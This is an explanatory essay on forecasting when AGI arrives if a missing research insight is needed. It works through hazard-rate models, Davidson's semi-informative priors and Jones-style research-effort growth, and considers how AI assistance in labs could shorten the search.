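# How long a missing AI insight would take to find when AI itself speeds up research

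## The missing-insight branch of a timeline forecast

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. A careful forecast gives the probability that AGI will arrive by each year, for example 10% by 2028, 50% by 2033 and 80% by 2050. People usually quote the median, the year by which that probability reaches 50%.

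These forecasts change quickly. The AI Futures Project revises its own about once a quarter. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of an AI company's human coders, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, long put AGI at least five to ten years away. Early in 2026 he cut that to three to five years, and by October to two or three, as 程 (2026) recounts in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*.

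The numbers also depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. Hassabis counts a system as AGI only if it can think original thoughts. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

The same forecasters get their dates by extending three trends: the speed-up AI gives programmers, the revenue of the leading AI company, and the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. Extending a trend to AGI makes sense if the methods behind it can take AI that far, but some people think those methods can't.

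### Two branches and a weight

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes what "current methods" means. Developers train a very large transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, to predict data that humans produced. They then adjust it in several further stages, partly by rewarding it for success at tasks, and freeze the result. When people use the model, it can spend extra computation on step-by-step reasoning and use outside tools.

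Either more of this, with more computing power and steady refinement, gets to AGI, or AGI also requires some idea that the recipe lacks. A forecaster who is unsure which is true can give each possibility a weight and add them up:

P(AGI by year t) = w × P(by t | methods suffice) + (1 − w) × P(by t | insight needed)

Here w is the probability that current methods suffice, and the vertical bar means "given that". The last term is the missing-insight branch.

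As an invented example, suppose that w is 0.6 and that the chance of AGI by 2035 is 80% if current methods suffice and 30% if they don't. The total is 0.48 + 0.12, or 60%. If the forecaster then becomes convinced that AI will greatly speed up the search for the missing idea and raises the 30% to 60%, the total rises to 72%. If w were 0.9, the same revision would raise the total by only three percentage points.

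So people who are confident in current methods can mostly ignore the missing-insight branch, at least for now. It will matter more to them if AGI is late. Take w = 0.6 again, and suppose AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if current methods suffice and a 15% chance if they don't. If 2030 ends without AGI, w falls to about 0.47 by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence). The missing-insight branch then has more than half the probability, although nobody has learned anything about what the missing idea might be.

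Much of the public argument about timelines is an argument about w. The subject here is the other unknown, P(by t | insight needed), and the two come apart more often than people notice. It is common to hear that chatbots can never become AGI and that AGI is therefore far away. The "therefore" only follows if P(by t | insight needed) is low, and it's a separate piece of work to show that it is. (Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay.)

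### What might be missing

Three candidates come up again and again.

- **Continual learning** is learning that never stops, with *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defining it as the absence of any line between a training phase and a phase of use.
- **Data efficiency** is the ability to pick up a skill from few examples, as people do when they learn to steer a robot remotely after very little practice, an example that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.
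- **Originality** is the ability to come up with a new idea, which Hassabis would test by giving an AI only the science known before 1901 and checking whether it could derive what Einstein published in 1905.

Patel sees the effort that companies now put into hand-crafting training examples as a sign that their models still lack the core of learning that an AGI must have. Genewein and colleagues think there is "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach falls short of AGI. They list continual learning, much longer working memory, and sound decision-making by AI agents in interactive environments among the missing abilities.

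That isn't a consensus for a low w. Genewein and colleagues class most of these gaps as "evolutions" of the current approach, because a large community is already working on them with the biggest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising a network, and they expect shifts to come when the evolutions reach a limit.

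Two people who agree that AI lacks continual learning can still disagree about which branch applies. If a lab could achieve it by retraining its models every night and giving them bigger memory stores, current methods suffice. If it requires a learning algorithm that nobody has thought of, the missing-insight branch applies. Within that branch, a moderate addition to the transformer should presumably take less time to find than a replacement for the whole approach.

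Genewein and colleagues also say that true paradigm shifts are near impossible to predict. That seems right about the content of a shift, since anyone who could describe the missing idea in detail would already have it. Forecasting how long the idea will take to find requires less knowledge. Seismologists can't name the day of the next large earthquake on a fault, but they can estimate the chance of one per decade. They have a long record of earlier earthquakes to work from, though, while the history of AI includes only a handful of comparable breakthroughs.

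### The wait as a hazard rate

Forecasters usually model this kind of event with a hazard rate, which is the chance that someone finds the insight in the next year, given that no one has found it yet. If the hazard rate is 10% a year, the chance of discovery is 10% in year one and 9% in year two, because there is a 90% chance that the search is still going and then a 10% chance that it succeeds. The chance that someone has found the insight after n years is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

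| Hazard per year | Found within 5 years | Found within 10 years | Found within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 3.1 years |

The hazard rises if AI makes the search more productive. In the 10% case, if the hazard doubles to 20% from the fourth year on, the chance of discovery within five years is 1 − (0.9³ × 0.8²), or 53%, instead of 41%. The gain is modest because the first three years passed at the old rate, so the timing of the speed-up matters as well as its size.

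The forecast also depends on how many insights are missing. If AGI needs two unrelated insights, each with a 10% chance of being found per year, the chance that researchers find both within ten years is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. The chance is lower if researchers can't start looking for one until they have found the other.

Discovery is also only part of the wait. After an idea first appears, people have to notice it, believe in it, make it work and scale it up before a system uses it at full strength. The date of AGI in this branch is therefore the date of discovery plus this development lag. With a 10% annual hazard and a two-year lag, AGI within five years requires a discovery within three, which lowers its probability from 41% to 27%. The lag matters a lot for a five-year forecast but barely changes a twenty-year one. The idea may already be in a paper that few people have read, in which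 case only the lag remains.

### Effort, uplift and taste

A hazard per calendar year doesn't account for whether a hundred people are searching or ten thousand. Many forecasters therefore count research effort, meaning researcher-years adjusted for how productive the researchers and their AI systems are. A hundred people working for a year supply 100 units of effort, or 200 if AI doubles their productivity.

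The factor of two in that example is the uplift, meaning how many times more work people get done with AI than without it. Estimates vary widely even for coding, where uplift has been studied most. Kokotajlo's median estimate in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is that AI makes programmers at leading AI companies twice as fast. He treats 1.04 times, the low end of what the testing organisation METR measured, as roughly a lower bound. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times.

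A research speed-up is how many times faster research as a whole advances once every bottleneck has had its effect, so it can be much smaller than the uplift on one task. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times faster, while nothing else changes, a week's work now takes 62.5% of a week, a speed-up of 1.6. Anthropic has reported a similar gap. In August 2026 it said that its AI model, Claude, wrote a large majority of the code that went into its products and that its research was significantly faster as a result, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

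Some of what remains is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. A researcher with good taste learns more from the same number of experiments, which matters a lot when computing power is limited. AI is improving at this too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But choosing the next step in an existing project still falls short of choosing the project itself, and finding a missing insight may depend more on choosing the project.

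### What the forecast needs, and where people disagree

To put a number on P(by t | insight needed), a forecaster has to settle six things:

- a prior, which is the chance of success to assume before looking at any details, given the decades of AI research that have already gone by without AGI;
- whether to measure the search in years or in research effort, since the field has grown enormously and the two give different answers;
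- a historical base rate, taken from the gaps between past advances of similar size;
- the share of research that looks for new methods at all, because work on polishing the current ones may contribute little to the search;
- how much AI speeds up that particular kind of research;
- the development lag.

The sharpest dispute is over how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). None of the work ran without humans. Claude models also did the rating, so the exact figures call for some caution. If AI already does this much in the labs,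 the search for the next big idea may run faster than any before it, and the intervals between past insights would then overestimate the wait.

The reply is that Anthropic measured the work of improving the kind of AI it already builds. An AI that lacks originality may help greatly with every part of a research project except the original part, and on the missing-insight view, progress is waiting on that part. The overall speedup depends heavily on how much of the search is spent testing ideas rather than having them. Suppose AI makes it ten times faster to test ideas and no faster to have them. The whole search then goes about 3.6 times as fast if testing takes up 80% of it, but about 1.2 times as fast if testing takes up 20%, in which case the old intervals are still a fair guide.

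## Priors based on the years already spent without success

The simplest way to estimate a hazard rate is from the number of years already spent without success. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and haven't managed it. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how much a forecaster can learn from that fact and very little else. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly updates on how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet. He asked what that person should have believed in 2021 about the chance of AGI in the years ahead.

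Davidson wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He forecast AGI as a whole, and counted a system as AGI only if it did the work at no more than the cost of a human. The method also applies to a single missing insight, with different inputs, but it is easier to follow first in his original case.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely to begin with. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the success rate you get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations.

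Counting one failure per year, there were 64 failed attempts to build AGI from 1956 to 2020, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 years in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high because the same rule, applied in 1956 when the field began, gives a 50% chance of AGI within the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten. Very ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and a person in 1956 could have known that. The rule starts with such a high probability that even 64 years without success don't lower its estimate enough.

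Laplace's rule also gives different answers for different units of time. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 99%, and if a trial is two years, the chance is 83%. Nothing about AI research makes a year the right unit, so this dependence is a flaw.

### The four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's machinery and turned its hidden choices into four inputs that a forecaster has to set on purpose.

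The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. Davidson writes it as 1/N, and Laplace's rule sets N to 2.

The number of virtual successes, v, sets how fast failures drag the estimate down. Laplace's pretended success makes v equal to 1. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/v)

The estimated hazard rate falls over time because, although the true chance per trial is constant in this model, each failure is a little more evidence that it is small. Suppose N is 100. With v = 0.1, fifty failures cut the estimate from 1/100 to 1/600. Davidson finds this drop far too large, since fifty failures in a row would not be very surprising if the chance were 1% a year. With v = 10, a hundred failures cut the estimate only to 1/110, which he finds too small a drop, because a run that long would have only about a 37% chance of happening at 1% a year.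 He settled on values of v between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1.

The regime start-time is the date from which failures begin to count. The usual choice is 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. Davidson also tried 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, and 5000 BC, because a sceptic might say that people have been trying to automate their work since antiquity. If every year since 5000 BC counts as a full trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 0.2%. But ancient years saw very little technological change, so he gave them less weight, and the years before 1956 then added up to only 139 to 220 trials, depending on the weighting. With N = 300, adding those trials lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% with a 1956 start to about 3%.

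The last input is the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year, a 1% rise in total researcher-years so far, or a 1% rise in the computing power used for the largest AI system. The last two definitions give more trials per year when the field grows fast, so they lead to earlier estimates for AGI.

With calendar years and v = 1, the arithmetic becomes very simple. After n failures the next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). Multiply that over m trials and everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so

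P(success within m further trials) = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's central case has N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, which gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Putting N = 2 into the same formula gives Laplace's 20%.

The formula also gives a median remaining wait of N − 1 + n trials. If N is much smaller than n, that is roughly n, so a wait that has lasted 64 years should last about 64 more, which is Lindy's law. If N is 300, the median remaining wait starts at 299 years and grows to 363 by 2020.

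The choice of time unit stops affecting the result if the forecaster picks N to match a belief about the chance of success over a fixed period. Suppose the forecaster thinks a new field has a 10% chance of building AGI in its first 20 years. Then N is 181 with yearly trials and 2,161 with monthly trials. After 64 years of failure, both give a 6.2% chance of AGI in the next 16 years.

At N = 300, the 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth. Davidson found that the failures alone can't justify a chance of AGI below roughly 5% by 2036, although people often cite them as proof that AGI must be far off. A lower estimate only makes sense for someone who believed, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

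### Choosing the first-trial probability

So most of the forecast depends on the value of N. To estimate it, Davidson looked at four reference classes, which are groups of past or possible developments that resemble AGI in some way.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
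| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Past developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the top row he listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out the fields that failed, so his cautious reading assumes only a 25% chance of success within a century.

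The second row is a check against implausibly high estimates. Scientists in 2020 were working on perhaps ten technologies that could transform society. If each had a high yearly chance of success, several should arrive every decade, but Davidson expected fewer than one every twenty years. The third row rests on the assumption that history contains only two transformations on this scale, and AGI can't be more likely than a transformation of any kind. The data on conjectures, collected by the research project AI Impacts, is the best, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

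Davidson calls all four arguments weak. His best guess is 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. In the calendar-year version, the best guess gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, and the range gives 1.5% to 8.9%.

For his overall estimate, he initially put 30% of the weight on versions based on calendar years, 30% on researcher-years, 30% on computing power and 10% on the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each version had predicted that AGI would not be built by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

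That shifting of weights also limits how high the first-trial probability can plausibly be. If we start with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and put 80% on the calendar-year version with N = 10, the belief that AGI is impossible rises to 67% by 2020, because the calendar-year version made success by then very likely. With N = 300 it rises only to 23%. Davidson found the larger jump implausible and took it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability for AGI below 1/20.

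### When success takes several steps

Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, because too much had to come first. A model with a single kind of trial wrongly makes the first year the most likely one for AGI to arrive. Davidson tested how much this error matters by building models in which AGI requires several separate achievements.

In one version the achievements can come in any order, and each has its own first-trial probability and its own run of failures. He chose those probabilities so that the chance of AGI within the first century stayed at 25%, the same as in the one-step model with N = 300. Requiring more achievements moves probability from the early years to the later ones, so the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

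In another version, the steps must happen in sequence, with at most one per year. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI starts far lower than in the one-step model and overtakes it after about 50 years. After that, the two chances stay within a factor of two of each other.

The agreement depends on Davidson assuming very little. He updated only on the fact that AGI didn't exist, which means that at least one step remained, and possibly only one. The probability falls sharply if a forecaster claims to know that several independent steps remain. Davidson calculated this using Laplace's generous N = 2 for each step and 64 years of failure at each. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one remaining step, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three. In this model, it makes no difference whether people have already completed 997 other steps, because success at those isn't evidence about the rest.

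That last assumption is very strong. If the remaining steps belong to the same field and can be solved by the same people and tools, finding one should make the others seem more likely to be found, and the chance of finding them all is higher than the product of their separate chances.

### From AGI to one missing insight

The missing-insight branch needs a prior for finding something smaller than AGI, in a field that already produces working systems, so two of the inputs should change.

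The count of years without success should start after 1970. Researchers then had neither the computers to test the idea that today's AI lacks nor most of the ideas it would build on, so the fact that they didn't find it is weak evidence of how hard it is to find. A natural starting date is 2017, when the transformer appeared and the search for what comes after it could begin.

The first-trial probability should be higher for one insight than for AGI, since the insight is only part of AGI. Davidson's any-order model shows roughly how much higher. If AGI requires two achievements, each needs a first-trial probability of 1/100 to keep the chance of AGI within a century at 25%. If it requires five, each needs 1/30, and if it requires ten, each needs 1/17.

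With N = 20, a start in 2017 and nine years of failure by the end of 2026, the chance of finding the insight within the next ten years is 10/(19 + 9 + 10), or 26%. The yearly hazard starts at 1/29, about 3.4%, and would fall to 1/39 after another ten years without success. The median remaining wait is 28 years. With a two-year development lag, the chance of AGI within ten years is 22%.

These inputs are illustrative. N = 20 amounts to saying that in 2017 the odds of finding the insight within 19 years were even, and other people would put it differently. Here is the ten-year chance under some alternatives:

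| First-trial probability | Start 2017 | Start 2012 | Start 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 36% | 30% | 11% |
| 1/20 | 26% | 23% | 10% |
| 1/50 | 15% | 14% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Moving the start of the count from 2017 to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, barely matters, but moving it back to 1956 matters a lot unless N is already large. A forecaster who restarts the count at every breakthrough, which is tempting because each one can be called the start of a new era, will never learn from a long wait.

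A second missing insight, with the same inputs and no connection to the first, would cut the ten-year chance from 26% to about 7%.

### Objections

Commenters on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post that explains Davidson's method, disagreed about whether it makes sense to model research as trials with a constant chance of success. One considered any conclusion from such a model worthless, because the earliest attempts at an invention have essentially no chance, and later ones not much more, until the prerequisites are in place and success becomes almost inevitable. Another offered the counterexample of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as light-bulb filaments, each about as likely to work as the last. The critic replied that Edison came at the end of nearly a century of work on electric light, and that inventors in ancient Greece would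 have made no progress in hundreds of years.

They describe different periods of the same history, and the model's start-time has to separate those periods. The search for a missing insight could be like Edison's, with the tools ready and many candidates to try, and then a constant chance of success per year is a fair approximation. Or the insight could depend on something else that nobody has yet, such as a much better theory of how brains learn. In that case 2017 is too early a start and the calculation needs more steps.

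Davidson replies that the trials are just a convenient way to produce a distribution over the total time AGI might take. He argues that any other reasonable distribution based on the same beliefs about difficulty would change the answer by less than a factor of two. The models with several steps support this, at least for the kinds he tried.

The objection that N is close to arbitrary is harder to answer. Davidson says one could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three in either direction. In the calendar-year version, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% with N at 100 and 1.6% with N at 900. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the choice of reference classes makes a very big difference to the conclusions. (It also gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his resulting chance of AGI by 2036. His first-trial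 probability is 1/300.) Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and Davidson wasn't sure what numbers those would yield.

He defends choosing N by pointing out that a neutral-looking rule like Laplace's also amounts to a choice, N = 2, and a bad one. That seems right, but it only shows that some N is better than 2. Comparable cases are harder to pick for a missing insight than for AGI, because people can roughly agree on what AGI would be, but nobody can describe the insight.

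The method leaves out evidence about how capable AI is, how fast it is improving, and how much of the work remains. Davidson acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence. He excluded it deliberately, to get a starting point that a forecaster can then adjust.

The economist Robin Hanson complained in his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) about papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. Another academic reviewer thought the overall estimate was about as reasonable as any single number could be, but objected to giving a single number. They said that averaging many priors into one discards information about the forecaster's uncertainty, which may matter for a decision. This reviewer also worried about factors that nobody had thought of, and about events such as a government turning against AI research, which would change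 the chance per trial midway. Davidson replied that a single probability is fine for someone who maximises expected value, which was the simplest place to start, and that people should treat the result as one perspective among several.

### The 2021 numbers in late 2026

Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. In the calendar-year version, 70 years of failure by the end of 2026 and ten years remaining give 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the shorter time left, because the yearly chance has only fallen from 1/364 to 1/370.

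These figures look very low compared with Hassabis's forecast of two or three years. Davidson left out evidence about what AI can already do, which explains the gap. In 2021 he thought this evidence should lower the estimate for the next few years, because AI was nowhere near being able to run a company, write a novel or do scientific research. Now, by Anthropic's own ratings, Claude leads some of the company's AI research, so a forecaster who starts from 2.6% and then accounts for this evidence should end up far above it.

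The adjustment is smaller if we assume that an insight is missing, because AI's successes are mainly evidence about whether that assumption is true. They are much weaker evidence about how close the insight is to being found. A prior that ignores AI's abilities is therefore a more sensible starting point for estimating when the insight will be found than for estimating when AGI will arrive overall.

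The calendar-year version is flawed because it ignores the growth of the field. Davidson's researcher-year version accounts for that growth, which raises his central estimate for 2036 from about 4% to 8%, even without allowing for AI doing some of the research.

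## Measuring the search in research effort instead of years

A calendar-year prior ignores the large growth in AI research. Davidson's central estimate is that the number of AI researchers has grown by about 11% a year. If that has been true since 1956, the last nine years contain about 61% of all researcher-years ever spent on AI. A forecaster who counts effort instead of years therefore gets different estimates of how much has been tried and how much soon will be.

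Measuring the search in research effort requires an assumption about how much one more researcher-year adds after many others. Most forecasters take this assumption from growth economics.

### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects present research. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is above zero, as better tools do, and less productive if it is below zero, perhaps because the easy ideas have already been found.

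Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L A^(φ−1). If φ were 1, A would drop out, and a growing workforce would make technology grow ever faster. But in the twentieth century the number of researchers rose exponentially while growth rates stayed roughly constant, so Jones concluded that φ is below 1. Each further 1% improvement then takes more researcher-years than the last, even if past discoveries help somewhat. Models like this are called semi-endogenous, because research drives progress but a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth.

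*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern across industries, products and firms. In its best-known example, doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In estimates for AI software, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance. The computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates the return to research effort in several fields. The return is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort when both grow steadily, so a return of 2 means that A grows twice as fast as effort.

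| Field | Return to research effort | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish (a chess program) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. The difficulty of finding new ideas seems to rise more slowly in software than in the economy as a whole. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, uses a default return of 1.25 for software, based on these results.

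*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the return at about 1 for the leading AI labs, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so have the labs' staff and chips. The figure is rough. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as one estimate cited in the paper suggests, the same calculation gives about 2.1. The method is also crude, since it only divides one growth rate by the other. When Erdil and colleagues applied it to Stockfish, they got 2.4, nearly three times their more careful estimate.

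They also found that US productivity and the number of US researchers have moved so closely together since 1948 that 66 yearly data points carry about as much information as three. The data can't rule out that researcher numbers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The effect is statistically significant for Stockfish (p = 0.004), but that is a single chess program. If extra effort makes no difference, the search should be measured in calendar years instead.

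### From the equation to a count of trials

Davidson turned the equation into a waiting-time model. Write R for all the researcher-years spent so far. If φ is below 1, solving the equation gives

A = constant × R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

With φ = 0.5, for example, m is 2, so a 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%, whether R goes from 1,000 to 1,010 or from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000. Davidson then assumed that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Every 1% rise in R is therefore also equally likely to produce it, so a trial is a 1% rise in total researcher-years. This definition doesn't depend on the exact value of φ, which is convenient because the estimates in the table vary widely.

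He could instead have assumed that each equal absolute increase in A had the same chance of producing AGI, but then each successive 1% of progress would be more likely to produce it than the last. He didn't think that impressive breakthroughs had become more frequent in that way.

To set a first-trial probability for the new kind of trial, he reasoned that his calendar-year figure of 1/300 was about right for a field growing at an ordinary rate. He took that rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of US research from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, R rises by 1% about 4.2 times a year, so 300 yearly trials are equivalent to about 1,269 of the new ones.

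AI has grown faster than that. Estimates ranged from 3% to 21% a year, and Davidson preferred 11%, from the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years. At 11% there are about 10.5 trials a year, which makes 671 from 1956 to 2020 and 168 from 2020 to 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore

168/(1,269 + 671 + 168) ≈ 8%

which is about double the 4.2% from calendar years. If the field had grown by 21% a year instead, the answer would only rise to 11%. Faster growth adds future trials, but it also means that more trials have already failed.

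If the forecast starts at the end of 2026 instead, about 734 trials have already failed. Ten more years of 11% annual growth in research effort add 105 trials, so the chance of AGI within those ten years is about 5%. If AI systems do enough of the research to make total effort grow by 50% a year, those years add about 407 trials and the chance is about 17%.

Trials come 3.9 times as fast, but the chance of success rises only by a factor of 3.4. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so some extra trials succeed only where the search would have succeeded anyway. The rest of the gap comes from learning from failure, since a faster search also accumulates failures faster. The odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise by the full factor of 3.9.

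The 17% also depends on a generous reading of "50% growth", in which total researcher-years since 1956 grow by 50% in the first year. That would require five times as much effort in 2027 as in 2026. If yearly effort instead starts at its 2026 level and grows by 50% a year, the ten years contain about 290 trials and the chance falls to 13%.

The same method works for a single missing insight. Converting the illustrative inputs from the earlier calendar-year version, N = 20 and a start in 2017, changes N to about 85 and nine years of failure to about 94 failed trials.

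| Research effort after 2026 | AGI within ten years (N = 300, start 1956) | One insight within ten years (N = 20, start 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (calendar years) | 3% | 26% |
| Stays at its 2026 level | 3% | 28% |
| Grows 11% a year | 5% | 37% |
| Grows 50% a year to 2030, then stays level | 8% | 48% |
| Grows 50% a year from its 2026 level | 13% | 62% |
| Total since 1956 grows 50% a year at once | 17% | 70% |

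The values in the insight column are sensitive to inputs that are little better than guesses. Still, assuming a rapidly growing workforce instead of a constant one changes them by more than 30 percentage points, about as much as a fairly large disagreement about the first-trial probability does.

### When the chance per trial is known

A simpler formula is available to a forecaster who is willing to fix the chance per trial in advance. If effort so far is R0 and it grows to R, the probability that the search is still going is

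(R0/R)^k

where k is roughly the percentage chance of success for each 1% rise in effort. At k = 1 the median wait is one doubling of total effort, which takes 6.6 years at 11% growth and 1.7 years at 50%. At k = 0.5 total effort has to quadruple, which takes 13.3 years at 11%.

The illustrative insight above starts 2027 with k at about 0.56. If we hold k there, the ten-year chance is 44% with 11% growth and 90% with 50% growth, compared with 37% and 70% in the table. The table's figures are lower because they account for uncertainty about k. A forecaster who fixes k will stay just as optimistic after any number of failures, so this version is best used only for quick estimates.

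Davidson considered and rejected giving every researcher-year the same chance of success, with no diminishing returns. In an exponentially growing field, this assumption puts most of the probability of AGI into a few decades, and even a thousand years of failure would not lower the estimated chance of success in the next year. He didn't think anyone's evidence about AGI could justify such confidence.

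I think this rejection is less secure for a missing insight, or at least it needs another argument.

Jones's equation describes a long stream of ideas in which researchers pick the easy ones first, but one particular hidden idea doesn't necessarily get harder to find as people find others. Suppose the chance of finding it is 5% this year and the field grows by 11% a year. If diminishing returns cancel out that growth, the yearly chance stays at 5%, and the chance of finding the idea within ten years is 40%. If every researcher-year counts equally, the yearly chance grows with the field, and the ten-year chance is 58%.

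### Counting computing power

Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. To set the first-trial probability, he asked how many doublings of computing power should count as one doubling of researcher-years. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computing power. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. Using a ratio of 5, he got a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. After including some estimates based on the computing power of brains and of evolution, he settled on 15%, with a range of 2% to 25%.

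The lower spending assumption now looks far too low. It implies that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 2,200 times the computing power of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year since 2010, which would produce a 2,200-fold rise in about five years. Most of the trials that Davidson cautiously spread over 16 years would therefore have happened by about 2025.

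The size of the largest training run is probably the wrong thing to count in a search for a missing insight, on the view that a bigger run of the current recipe doesn't test the idea the recipe lacks. Computing power for experiments is more relevant, and it is most of what the labs use. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs.

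### Duplicated work, serial work and whose effort counts

Twice as many researchers may not do twice as much useful work, because some of them try the same things. Economists model this by raising research input, L, to a power λ (lambda) below 1. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39, so doubling the number of tests sped up progress by only about 31%.

A constant λ makes no difference to Davidson's central case, because it shrinks the expected growth, the past growth and the future growth in the same proportion, so the fraction stays the same. Duplication matters only if it gets worse. It might, because thousands of copies of one AI model seem more likely to have the same ideas than thousands of people. If that made 50% growth count as only 22%, the highest figures in the table would fall from 17% to 9% for AGI and from 70% to 53% for the insight.

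Some work also has to happen in order. In Davidson's model, 1,000 people working for a year achieve as much as 100 people working for ten, and he acknowledges that it leaves out the benefit of spreading research over time. If an insight requires six experiments done one after another, and each takes six months to run and understand, the search takes at least three years however many people join it. A forecaster can allow for this by giving some weight to the calendar-year version. With equal weights, the chance of finding the insight within ten years would be about 32% with 11% growth and 48% with the fastest growth in the table.

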